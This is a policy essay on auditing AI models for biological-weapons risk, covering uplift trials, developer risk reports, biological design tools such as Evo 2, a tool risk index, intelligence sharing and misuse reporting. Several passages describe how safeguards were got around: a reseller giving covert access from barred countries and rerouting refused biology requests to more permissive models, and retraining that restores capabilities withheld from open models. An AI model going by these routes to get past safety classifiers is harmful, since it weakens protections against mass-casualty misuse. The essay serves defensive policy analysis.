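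Whether a trial justifies relaxing a company's protections can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues' trial didn't show that models help novices make a virus, so a company that waited for proof of danger could cite it as a reason to relax its protections. The trial also didn't rule out that models more than double the success rate, so a company that required proof of safety would have to keep them. A threshold should specify which standard of proof applies before anyone sees the results.

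Companies have relied on earlier findings when making later ones. *BioTIER* summarises recent decisions on two models, and in both the company kept an existing classification. OpenAI again classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to Level 3 but judged that it didn't cross CB-2. It acknowledged that without safeguards the model would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7, which it had judged effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6. Even if each comparison is reasonable, small increases can add up to a large one, so testers should sometimes compare a new model with one from a year or two earlier.

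Test results also need to be turned into an estimate of risk, a problem GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* addresses. The same uplift is much more dangerous if a hundred groups are trying to make biological weapons and failing for lack of knowledge than if only two are. Only security agencies have a chance of knowing how many such groups exist, and even they may have only a rough idea.

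#### Auditing the developer's argument

Since early 2026, Anthropic has explained its reasoning in long Risk Reports. The February 2026 report treats the production of novel weapons as a separate threat and includes evidence about jailbreaks and how the company deals with them. Outsiders can therefore examine the company's argument as well as a set of scores.

SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of one such report. According to its review, an assessor needs all the non-public data behind the company's decision, and answers to follow-up questions, to reach a public conclusion. This kind of review is closer to an audit than anything else in the biological field, because the reviewer can ask whether the evidence supports the company's claim and which missing test would change the answer.

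A parallel review shows that such an exercise can produce findings unfavorable to the company. METR (2026) examined a different section of the February report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR, which also saw non-public material, said it didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It published its assessment and a description of its review process.

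SecureBio is well qualified to do the same for biology, but it isn't disinterested. Mueller and Donoughe say that it licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies, has tested their models before release, and has supplied data used to design them. It also has a biological research contract with CAISI. If a company's argument relies on SecureBio's tests, SecureBio would partly be reviewing its own work. A reviewer from a national laboratory could more easily avoid this problem, which is common in a field with so few experts.

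Outside review also still happens only by invitation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but didn't, according to thezvi. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical or biological risks, though it gave outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. CAISI or UK AISI may have tested the model for biological risks in confidence. If so, the company's public account doesn't include what they found.

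A security agency could contribute to such an audit without running any tests. Every argument that a model is safe enough includes assumptions about attackers, such as how patient they are or whether they could get hired by a contractor. An agency could point out which of those assumptions are wrong.

### What is public and what is secret

The public can read about the virology test's design, and can read the two large novice studies from 2026, the companies' summaries of their own decisions, and the two governments' joint reports from late 2024.

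Other material is private but not classified, including SecureBio's unpublished question sets and the full versions of company reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that its public version omits proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses, but a reader can't tell which of these accounts for a particular gap. CAISI's unpublished evaluations may also belong in this category, at least those it ran outside classified settings.

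The classified material includes the NNSA's nuclear tests and the knowledge behind its list. It is unclear how much classified material exists on biological weapons, because no agency has published a result from a classified test.

Agencies could publish more without creating an information hazard. A short notice could give the model version, whether its safeguards were on, how many experts took part and for how long, and whether the result supported the company's finding. These details would not reveal the experts' questions to an attacker.

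## Auditing specialised biological models

Tests for general-purpose models mostly depend on written answers, which specialised biological models usually can't produce. A protein-design tool might take a description of a shape and return a string of amino acids, while a genome model continues a stretch of DNA roughly as a chatbot continues a sentence.

An expert also cannot tell whether a new protein will work by reading its sequence. Other software can estimate whether the protein will fold, but only laboratory tests can show whether it works. Hanke and colleagues report that when researchers made redesigned proteins of the kind that DNA screening software had missed, the proteins were not active enough. An output that looks dangerous may therefore be useless. A computer check can also reject a design that would have worked.

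Auditors also often have no refusals to test, because few specialised models have safeguards. Hanke and colleagues say that filters on inputs and outputs are meaningful only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Google DeepMind does this with the AlphaFold Server, where it explored blocking a small number of viral proteins. An audit of a specialised model therefore mostly tests what the model can do.

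The likely attacker is also different. According to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), misuse was likely to come first from well-resourced, technically competent actors, such as people in state weapons programmes. Auditors would learn little about such actors from a trial with undergraduates. They would do better to estimate how much time a model would save a competent team, and an intelligence agency may know where a particular team is losing time. However, general-purpose agents have made the paper's assumption less reliable. Zakaria warns that a tool's technical complexity doesn't make it safe once someone connects it to a model that can plan and reason.

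Red-teaming is harder to apply to specialised biological models than to chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that using a tool to design a novel virus and then testing its virulence would probably be too dangerous and too expensive. A chatbot tester can check whether the model reproduces existing knowledge, but this test would create new knowledge about weapons. A government laboratory that ran it might also have to answer questions under the Biological Weapons Convention.

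An auditor can still examine a specialised model before training, before release and after release. In May 2025, however, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that they knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

### Before training

The most detailed proposal for the earliest stage is a five-part risk-benefit review by Hanke and colleagues, mainly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The table applies the review to a hypothetical research project, in which a university group wants to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity so that vaccine makers can prepare for them.

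| Component | What happens | The invented proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Review trigger | Someone checks whether the model is likely to have a capability of concern or will learn from sensitive data | The stated purpose is itself a capability of concern, so the review goes ahead |
| Risk review | Reviewers assess the expected capabilities, the data and the planned release | The group plans open weights and expects to beat existing open models, and both raise the risk |
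| Benefit review | Reviewers ask what good the model would do, how soon, and whether a safer approach would do as well | A vaccine maker has agreed to use the predictions next year |
| Integration | Reviewers combine the two assessments into one | Large benefit, but too much risk for an open release |
| Proportionate mitigation | Reviewers recommend safeguards that fit the risk | The group publishes its findings and gives the model only to vetted users |

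Either condition alone triggers a review. "Sensitive data" means anything in the top four of five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort datasets by how much they could contribute to misuse. The data condition requires less judgement because developers know what is in their training sets. The capability condition depends on what the developer can "reasonably anticipate". Hanke and colleagues took this phrase from American oversight of laboratory research, and they admit that experts apply it differently.

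The risk reviewers then consider how many worrying capabilities the model is likely to have, how severe they are, how many pathogens they would apply to, and how easily someone could modify the model to add more. The risk is also higher if a group has sensitive data that nobody else can get, because an existing open model is then less likely to have the same capability.

Methods for assessing benefits are much less developed. Hanke and colleagues found none for biological models and borrowed one that RAND had designed for laboratory research. They want developers to show a clear, near-term use in public health. This requirement would suit the vaccine proposal but could disadvantage basic science, where the most useful applications often come from research that wasn't aimed at any.

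The framework has no numerical scoring system, so two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same model. Hanke and colleagues suggest that at least two independent reviewers assess each case, with standard examples to guide them, and that an anonymised registry record the decisions. The registry would show how often reviewers disagree. It would also give a new committee earlier decisions to work from, which is perhaps more useful at the start.

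Timing matters most for the safeguards, because a developer can easily leave data out of a training set, but only before training. Review at this stage also lets a group budget for later measures, such as a trusted research environment, where outside scientists run their code alongside a protected model and take away only results that a custodian has checked. The group can also make conditional commitments, such as agreeing to restrict access if tests show that the model can predict viable variants of viruses absent from its training data. As a last resort, the reviewers can recommend that nobody build the model.

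Governments have barely begun to ask for any of this. A US policy of May 2024 recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous new agent. A year later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, and Hanke and colleagues had seen no new version when they published in June 2026. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice and says its grant terms cover misuse, but it has given few details.

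The reviewers would also lack information that security agencies hold. Hanke and colleagues concede that classified intelligence is often unavailable to those who would need it, and that national-security bodies have few channels into academic reviews. An agency could partly address this by giving the main funders a short unclassified list of capabilities it wants to hear about. It could then look at the few proposals that match, without explaining why each item is on the list.

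### Before release

Pannu and colleagues start from the outcomes that US policy already treats as worrying in laboratory research, and for each one they describe a matching ability that auditors can look for in an AI model. Their first category has nine outcomes, including making a pathogen more virulent, harder to detect or able to infect new hosts. The second has four and concerns pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They argue that auditors should begin with the second category because a toxin can kill a lot of people but can't spread by itself.

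They define capabilities without reference to particular pathogens, because a list of pathogens would have the same gaps here as in DNA screening. At the time, they judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, the generation of viral variants that evade existing immunity. They also want standardised, repeatable tests, and note that learning that most models lack these capabilities would be very informative.

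To turn a capability into a test, an auditor can often reuse a scientific benchmark. ProteinGym, for example, is a public collection of laboratory measurements showing how mutations affect proteins. The model gives each mutant a score according to how plausible it finds the sequence. The auditor ranks the mutants by the model's scores and by how well they worked in the laboratory, then measures how closely the two rankings agree. With no ties, the usual measure is

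ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of mutants and d is the difference between a mutant's two ranks. Suppose a harmless enzyme has five mutants, which the laboratory ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a model that was guessing would average about 0.

This sort of test is cheap and repeatable, and the auditor needs no dangerous material. It is limited, though, because ranking known mutants is easier than inventing a useful one, and the benchmark can cover only proteins that researchers have already measured. A good score on viral proteins is a reason to investigate further, and a poor score is moderately reassuring.

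The next step is laboratory work on a harmless stand-in, which US officials have called a "peaceful proxy". The model redesigns a safe protein whose function is easy to measure, then technicians make the designs and count how many work. Pannu and colleagues say that an ideal stand-in would measure the capability of concern accurately while keeping the risk of an accident low. These aims conflict because the proteins most similar to a dangerous one are usually fairly dangerous themselves.

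Developers should also decide in advance which results would make them restrict or change the model. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, have signed a public commitment to evaluate their systems before release. But the commitment didn't define what counts as a dangerous capability, and there were still no standards for the tests when Pannu and colleagues wrote.

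### Evo 2 and the phage genomes

Evo 2 is the best-known case of a developer taking precautions before training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities and trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, but kept bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria.

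The Arc Institute credited Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory with helping the team develop and release the model responsibly. She also co-authored the paper, so her role was closer to an in-house adviser's than an outside auditor's. It is unclear whether the team consulted a security agency.

The developers then repurposed ProteinGym as a biosecurity evaluation to check whether leaving out the data had worked, as Pannu and colleagues describe. Evo 2 did little better than chance on proteins from human viruses, although it performed well on many other tasks. Hanke and colleagues cite Evo 2 and two earlier models as evidence that leaving out data can weaken misuse-related abilities while preserving a model's general usefulness. The lost capability mostly affects virologists who study human disease.

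The team released the weights, code and training data, so the precaution had to remain effective whatever users did with them. Researchers have since found that further training may restore withheld capabilities. Auditors of an open model should therefore state whether their finding covers only the released version or also versions that a capable user could make from it.

In September 2025, a group led by Brian Hie of Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using the Evo models to design complete genomes for phages, the kind of virus the models' developers had kept in the training data. The designs were based on ΦX174, a well-studied phage with only about 5,400 letters of DNA. The researchers made nearly 300 of them and tested them on a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Sixteen produced working phages. Some of these outcompeted ΦX174, and a mixture of them overcame resistance in three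 bacterial strains that ΦX174 could not infect. Such mixtures might one day help treat infections that antibiotics can't cure.

Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the RAND index, told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that the design of small organisms was a "huge" advance but confined to a "very narrow subdomain of biology". Both points seem right. A model had written whole viral genomes that worked, but the researchers started from a natural template and used their own expertise to choose among the model's suggestions, and about 95% of the chosen designs still failed.

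When most designs fail, an auditor with a small budget may test too few to see one that works. If about 5% of designs work, an auditor who tests 20 at random has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes and wrongly concluding that the model can't do the job. Reducing that chance to 5% takes more than 50 designs. It would be sensible for auditors to calculate how many designs they need before they start, and to report how large a success rate they could have missed.

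The phages are also not a good stand-in for human viruses in this case. The developers trained the Evo models on phages and excluded viruses that infect humans and other animals, so success with phages is weak evidence about how the models would perform on human viruses. Hanke and colleagues note that the experiments raised concerns about similar approaches to small viruses with pandemic potential, but nobody can safely test whether those approaches would work. An auditor choosing a stand-in has to consider the model's training data as well as how similar the two organisms are.

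It is hard to say what a formal review before training would have added. A plan to include viruses that infect humans would very likely have met the data condition, and the reviewers would presumably have recommended what the developers did anyway. The reviewers might have pressed harder on whether to release the weights.

### After release: the tool index

After release, governments can at least keep track of which tools are available. GovAI suggested that they regularly survey the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities, which they can do without an access agreement or a laboratory. The Global Risk Index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the closest thing to such a survey.

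Its compilers began with eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- prediction of interactions between hosts and pathogens
- immune-system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

According to Zakaria, their search found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, which they cut to 57 for closer assessment. They recorded when each tool had come out, where it came from, which steps towards a weapon it might affect and how it might change. They then scored its misuse-relevant capability, from "very low" to "critical", and its maturity and availability, or roughly how ready it is to use and how easily someone could get it. They combined the two scores to place each tool in one of three bands.

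| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Remaining tools | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

To illustrate how the two measures interact with a simplified, invented example, suppose each runs from 1 to 5, the composite is their product, and Red begins at 15 and Amber at 8. The index's own rule may differ.

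| Invented tool | Capability | Maturity and availability | Product | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts immune escape; mature, with open weights | 4 | 5 | 20 | Red |
| The same tool, open only to vetted users | 4 | 2 | 8 | Amber |
| Improves enzymes for washing powder; open weights | 1 | 5 | 5 | No immediate action |
| Has a critical capability; one laboratory holds the only copy | 5 | 1 | 5 | No immediate action |

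The vetted version drops a band although its capability hasn't changed, which fairly rewards careful release. The last row is more troubling because simple multiplication gives the most dangerous tool the same score as the washing-powder one, although a foreign intelligence service might be able to steal the only copy. A security agency would probably want an extra rule that puts any tool with a critical capability in at least the Amber band. It might also want to adjust the scores for what it knows about particular actors. Chan and colleagues propose their own risk tiers, which they call a heuristic for coordination, and say that a capability's tier depends on context.

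Figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) imply that eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. The same report cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard. The larger survey that Hanke and colleagues cite found a lower rate, under 1.5%, probably because it covered more obscure tools.

The index is a way to decide which tools to audit, not an audit itself. It also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND describes such assessments as "mostly static". RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory would search the web automatically, use a language model to read technical descriptions, and pass likely concerns to experts. Developers would get a calculator that turns a tool's features and release plans into a self-assessment, though RAND says the result won't count as a safety certificate.

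Automated searches will still miss some models. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two model databases and found that the general one listed only the original version of a well-known protein-design tool, while the specialised one also listed its successors. Another influential tool was missing from the dataset. This short hackathon paper gives only rough counts, but an agency that relied on one general registry would have the same problem.

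Manlangit and colleagues also point out that the index doesn't name the 57 tools, which they interpret as a deliberate choice to avoid an information hazard. That seems wise, since a public list of the 13 Red tools would help people looking for tools to misuse. But developers can't fix problems they don't know about, and it is unclear whether RAND told the developers of those 13 tools. A security agency that receives the detailed assessments should at least make sure the developers are informed.

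Agencies can monitor more than RAND can. For instance, they can check whether a suspected weapons programme has started hiring people who know how to use a particular tool. They could also watch for the datasets and capabilities in the National Academies' "if-then" strategy, which Luhachack and colleagues describe as monitoring through observable indicators.

### Who would audit a university group

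A professor with a promising protein model has several possible auditors, none of them ideal.

The university's biosafety committee is nearby and already reviews laboratory work, but its members may know little about AI and, according to Hanke and colleagues, would need training. The funder has the most influence because it can withhold money, though it may also lack expertise. A non-profit such as RAND or SecureBio knows the field but has few staff. A national laboratory could add computing power, laboratories and some knowledge of real weapons programmes, but foreign members of the group might be uneasy about working with it, and the professor might worry that it would classify the results.

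The professor who has to flag the model for review has a conflict of interest, and may prefer not to flag it if doing so could delay a grant. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that funders check independently when they read grant applications. A company's internal board faces a similar temptation to protect the product.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the funder to pay two outside reviewers, who could refer difficult cases to a named contact at a national laboratory. The contact would see only a few proposals a year and could answer some questions without revealing secrets, for instance by saying that a particular capability matters less than the reviewers think.

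There seems to be no published price for such a review, but a rough calculation suggests the paper stage would be cheap. If two reviewers each spent three days on a model at $1,000 a day, the review would cost $6,000, or 1.2% of a $500,000 grant. At that rate, reviewing all 28 Red and Amber tools in the index would take 168 working days, less than a year's work for one person. The compilers didn't score the other 1,074 tools, so the number needing review could be higher. Difficult cases would also take longer than three days.

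Later stages cost more. Computer-based tests need someone who can adapt a benchmark to an unfamiliar model, which may take weeks. Laboratory tests need materials, technicians and enough designs to avoid the small-sample problem. Vetted access keeps costing money after the grant ends, because someone has to run the server and check applicants. A funder that requires vetted access should be ready to pay for it, since few university groups could.

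### The cost to useful science

Scientists have good reasons to be wary of another committee. *Virologist Opinions*, a 2025 paper on AI and dual-use research, warns that poorly designed measures could stifle the benefits without reducing the risk much, and that judging a tool by its theoretical potential for misuse may overstate the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of biological tools and language models were early and often speculative or limited in method, and concluded that the systems then available posed no immediate risk. That review predates Evo 2 and the phage experiments, but its criticism of the methods still partly applies. The index, for instance, largely assesses potential and doesn't measure how much a tool would help an attacker.

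Delays in reviewing models can also do harm. A vaccine model that waits six months for approval may come too late for that season, and a rival in a country with no review may publish before a doctoral student can. Hanke and colleagues accept that slow or inconsistent mandatory reviews could push development towards places with weaker oversight, and might increase overall risk.

They reply that reviews should move quickly and apply to very few models, since most would never meet the trigger conditions. For those that do, they argue that setting expectations at the start is fairer than imposing demands when a group is ready to publish. They would also keep the process voluntary until it has proved useful and workable.

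This answers the objection well in principle, but oversight committees tend to widen their scope, and a cautious university may send every virus-related model for review to protect itself. A time limit would help. If the reviewers hadn't replied within, say, 30 days, the project could go ahead unless the funder identified a specific pandemic-level concern.

Nobody yet knows how long a review would take or how often two panels would agree. Hanke and colleagues suggest testing the process on historical cases, which wouldn't delay anyone's research. A funder could give two separate panels the original proposals for a dozen existing models, some from the Red band and some harmless, and ask a security agency to comment on a few. Comparing the decisions would show whether the panels could identify the dangerous models without holding up the rest.

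## Sharing threat intelligence and reports of misuse

Security agencies and AI companies each hold information about misuse that the other lacks, but they don't seem to exchange it routinely. Hersman and Nelson (2026) write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that companies prepare mainly for a lone individual who wants to make a pandemic virus, and pay less attention to state programmes, chemical weapons and agents that don't spread from person to person. They also suggest that some companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. This is speculation, and commercial pressure would explain the retreat at least as well.

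### From a classified assessment to a company's test

Agencies share some intelligence with companies by publishing it. In its public threat assessment for 2026, the US intelligence community said that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic cited this assessment when it explained the biological safeguards on its model Fable 5. The assessment gives a company reason to take the threat from states seriously, but it doesn't help the company decide which questions to put to its model. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, is more specific. In December 2021 the department added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, so a company that sees one of those names in a user's grant application can quickly look it up.

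The more useful details are usually classified. Suppose an informant tells an agency that a group with two trained microbiologists has spent a year failing at one stage of production. The agency's report would identify the group and the stage, and might reveal where the informant works. To share any of it, an analyst adds a tear line, which marks the text below it as releasable at a lower classification. Below the line, the analyst might write only that a small group with graduate training has struggled with a middle stage of production and has looked online for help.

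The agency that recruited the informant has to approve the wording, since a careless phrase could get someone killed. If only one group in the world has that problem, even a vague description of it may reveal too much.

The company's testers then need to turn the sentence into something they can measure. They could pick a harmless microbe that is similarly difficult to work with, describe a series of failed experiments to the model, and check whether it finds the fault more often than a person with a search engine. They could also adjust their monitoring to flag a user who keeps asking about the same failure for weeks, and they do not need the group's name for either task.

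When a tear line would remove too much, an agency can brief people instead. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects clearances for company staff to remain scarce and slow to obtain. She proposes a core of cleared experts, supplemented by one-time "read-ons", in which someone without general access hears about a single sensitive matter after promising to keep it secret. A read-on suits a decision, such as whether to delay a release, but is less suitable for designing a test, because the person briefed can't explain the information to the engineers. If a head of safety returns from a briefing and orders an unusual test without giving a reason, staff can infer something about the secret from the test.

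The agency can also keep the secret information to itself and test the model on its own classified computers. The developer then has to trust the government with a copy of its most valuable property, and the government needs enough computing power to run it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos* recommends that the Energy Department buy dedicated computing power and negotiate access to leading models for research in secure environments. After testing, the agency still has to write a less sensitive version of the results that it can share with the developer, like the list of warning signs used to build Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

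All this takes time. Companies now release new models every few months, so a warning that spends half a year in review may concern a model the company has already replaced. Hersman wants "time-driven downgrading", in which a report's classification level is lowered on a set schedule.

### Staff and scientists outside the system

American security clearances normally require citizenship. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the person who best understands a company's biological classifier may well be ineligible for one. Export law is another obstacle, because giving controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

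Hersman says that spreading sensitive information widely within AI companies would be neither realistic nor appropriate, especially in those that employ non-citizens. That is probably right for security, but a few Americans at the company would then be giving instructions they couldn't justify to their colleagues. Britain is a little more flexible because its routine security check depends more on years of residence than on nationality, but a cleared researcher at Google DeepMind in London would still need American consent to see American intelligence.

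University groups are harder to reach, partly because they lack security offices. American universities also rely on an exemption from export controls for research that they are free to publish, and they can lose it for a project if they accept limits on publication or on foreign students' participation.

An unclassified tear line is therefore about the only intelligence product that could reach most developers of specialised biological models, and it would have to arrive before they released the weights. A research funder could send the same warning to everyone it supports in a field, which would also avoid singling out the group that worried the agency.

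### How a suspicious chat becomes a report

A company's report to the government usually starts with a classifier that flags or blocks a conversation. The company then looks at the account's other activity and at details such as the user's apparent location and the institution the work is for. A reviewer who knows some biology reads the material, and investigators look for linked accounts. The company may then do nothing, restrict the user, close the account or tell the authorities.

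Reporting a user requires more confidence than closing their account. A company can ban someone for breaking its terms of service on fairly modest evidence, but a report to the FBI may lead to an investigation, like the one the artist Steve Kurtz faced over $256 worth of bacteria.

Before sending a report, staff should remove whatever the recipient doesn't need, such as names, email addresses and unrelated conversations. They can replace the account name with a code and keep the dates, the general line of work and the reason for concern. An agency that wanted the person's identity would then need a subpoena or a warrant. Removing names protects people less in biology than it might in a fraud case, because only a handful of laboratories may study a certain virus in a certain way, so a description of the project can identify the researcher.

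American law gives companies limited guidance on reporting misuse. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers of communications services may voluntarily give the government, with an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. How the act applies to chatbots is unsettled, and a grant application for research that might begin next year is unlikely to qualify as an emergency. Congress has not generally required companies to report biological misuse of AI models, so agencies mostly rely on voluntary reports.

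In 2023, a warning about misuse could reach the government through something as informal as a visit. Hersman and Nelson describe how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a pandemic agent to a briefing with officials in the building next to the West Wing. He told them that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The briefing evidently made an impression, but it worked because Casagrande knew which officials to approach.

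### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of suspicious biological use. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons development. The report describes five cases.

| What the user was working on | How the safeguards responded | What Anthropic says it did |
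|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests | Banned the accounts, helped take down the networks behind them, told other AI companies and government authorities |
| Plans and data analysis for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to the company's weakest models | Banned the user |
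| A grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Allowed it, as the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Banned the user |
| A collection of animal venoms and a design tool for painkillers, which could also produce paralysing compounds | Largely allowed it | Banned the user for evading regional restrictions |
| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it | Banned the user for evading regional restrictions |

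In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the work as civilian while placing it at a military research institute. The investigation found a reseller whose platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The reseller also used a service that did not retain customers' prompts, so Anthropic had much less to examine.

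Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the write-ups.

This is the only case in which Anthropic says it shared its findings with government authorities, which it doesn't name. For the other four cases, it mentions bans and improvements to its safeguards. Anthropic also says in general terms that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which may cover some of those four.

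Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It also pointed out that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A user could therefore answer an investigator honestly and still be contributing to a weapon.

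The coverage lost some of this caution. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz in The New York Times, described "several potential plots", although it also reported that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. The word "plots" implies harmful intent, which Anthropic had declined to assert.

Anthropic banned the users in the two toxin cases because of where they were. An American professor asking for the same help would not have broken any regional rule, so Anthropic would have had to judge the biology alone. That would have been difficult because its classifier allowed most of this work by design. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses.

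Outsiders can't check much of the account. Anthropic itself judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited and mostly clerical help. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should offer advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, because it would sell that access. But the report includes several details unflattering to Anthropic, such as the operator's return and the grant application on poxviruses, which one of its best models drafted in full in about an hour.

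An intelligence service could have helped most with the military institute, because it may already have known whether the institute does weapons work or only vaccine research for soldiers. Neither Anthropic nor any agency has said publicly that an agency shared this information.

### Nine real suspects and a thousand false alarms

Cases like these are selected from an enormous amount of ordinary use. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. Its classifier flags 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, which would be very good performance. It catches nine of the ten. It also flags 0.1% of 999,990 innocent people, or about 1,000. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is

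9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The table adds a human review that keeps 90% of the malicious users it sees and clears 98% of the innocent ones.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still suspected after review | about 8 | about 20 | 29% |

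At two hours per person, the review would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one specialist. A company could afford that. An FBI field office would struggle to handle all 1,009 names unreviewed, and might stop reading the company's reports. For half the classifier's flags to be correct without human review, the company would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 111,000 innocent users.

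It is probably optimistic to assume that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the classifier, because both see the same text and a virologist's questions look alarming to both. Most activity seems to be innocent science even where suspicion starts high. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

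In this example, company staff read the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people, some of whom will have discussed unpublished research or their own illnesses. If the company reports everyone the reviewer still suspects, it will report about 20 innocent people to the government. Most would probably be biologists, and if the company also treats a foreign institution as a warning sign, many would be foreign biologists.

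Companies could reduce the harm by letting only trained staff read flagged chats and by deleting the files of people they have cleared. But companies need to keep some records long enough to notice a pattern that develops over weeks. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require at least basic data retention. A drug company with valuable secrets may want none of its prompts kept, which is why some services don't keep them.

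### RAND's case for combining weak signals

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine measures for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks (RAND, 2026). Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. A fourth expands screening of biological products and their customers. Three more aim to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring AI model use in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

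The argument for sharing threat intelligence starts from the premise that safeguards work better against some attackers than others. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) says that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state programme. The report reasons that if determined actors can get around each barrier, governments also need a way to detect them.

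An attacker might try several models, ask several DNA suppliers for quotes and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone who saw all of it would recognise a pattern. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND concludes that detecting such patterns requires central infrastructure that no single body can provide. The chikungunya case gives this argument some support, because the reseller sent refused requests to rival models and no single AI company could see all of the activity until Anthropic told the others.

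The benefit of combining signals depends on whether they are independent. To continue the invented example, suppose that DNA suppliers would flag half of the malicious users and 1% of the innocent ones, regardless of whether the classifier had flagged them. Of the 1,009 people whom the classifier flagged, suppliers would also flag four or five malicious users and ten innocent ones. Nearly a third of the people flagged by both would be malicious, compared with less than 1% of those flagged by the classifier, but requiring both flags would miss more than half of the malicious users.

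But many of the innocent people would be virologists, who both ask about viruses and order viral DNA. If suppliers flagged 20% of them, there would be 200 false alarms, and only about 2% of the joint flags would be correct. Investigators may learn more from inconsistencies than from counting flags. A customer who gives the DNA supplier one affiliation and the AI company another would stand out among virologists.

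Someone would also have to confirm that the two customers are the same person. Companies could compare scrambled versions of payment details or phone numbers, so that each learned only about matches. This method would work poorly against users like those in Anthropic's cases, some of whom came through resellers with newly created identities.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology*, a 2026 paper, recommends measures that include screening metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis. This would link the design of DNA more directly to its manufacture, because a supplier could ask which tool had produced an unusual sequence and check whether the tool's records raised concerns. Someone who had run an open model at home could not supply a trustworthy log, but refusing to provide one might itself be a reason for a closer look.

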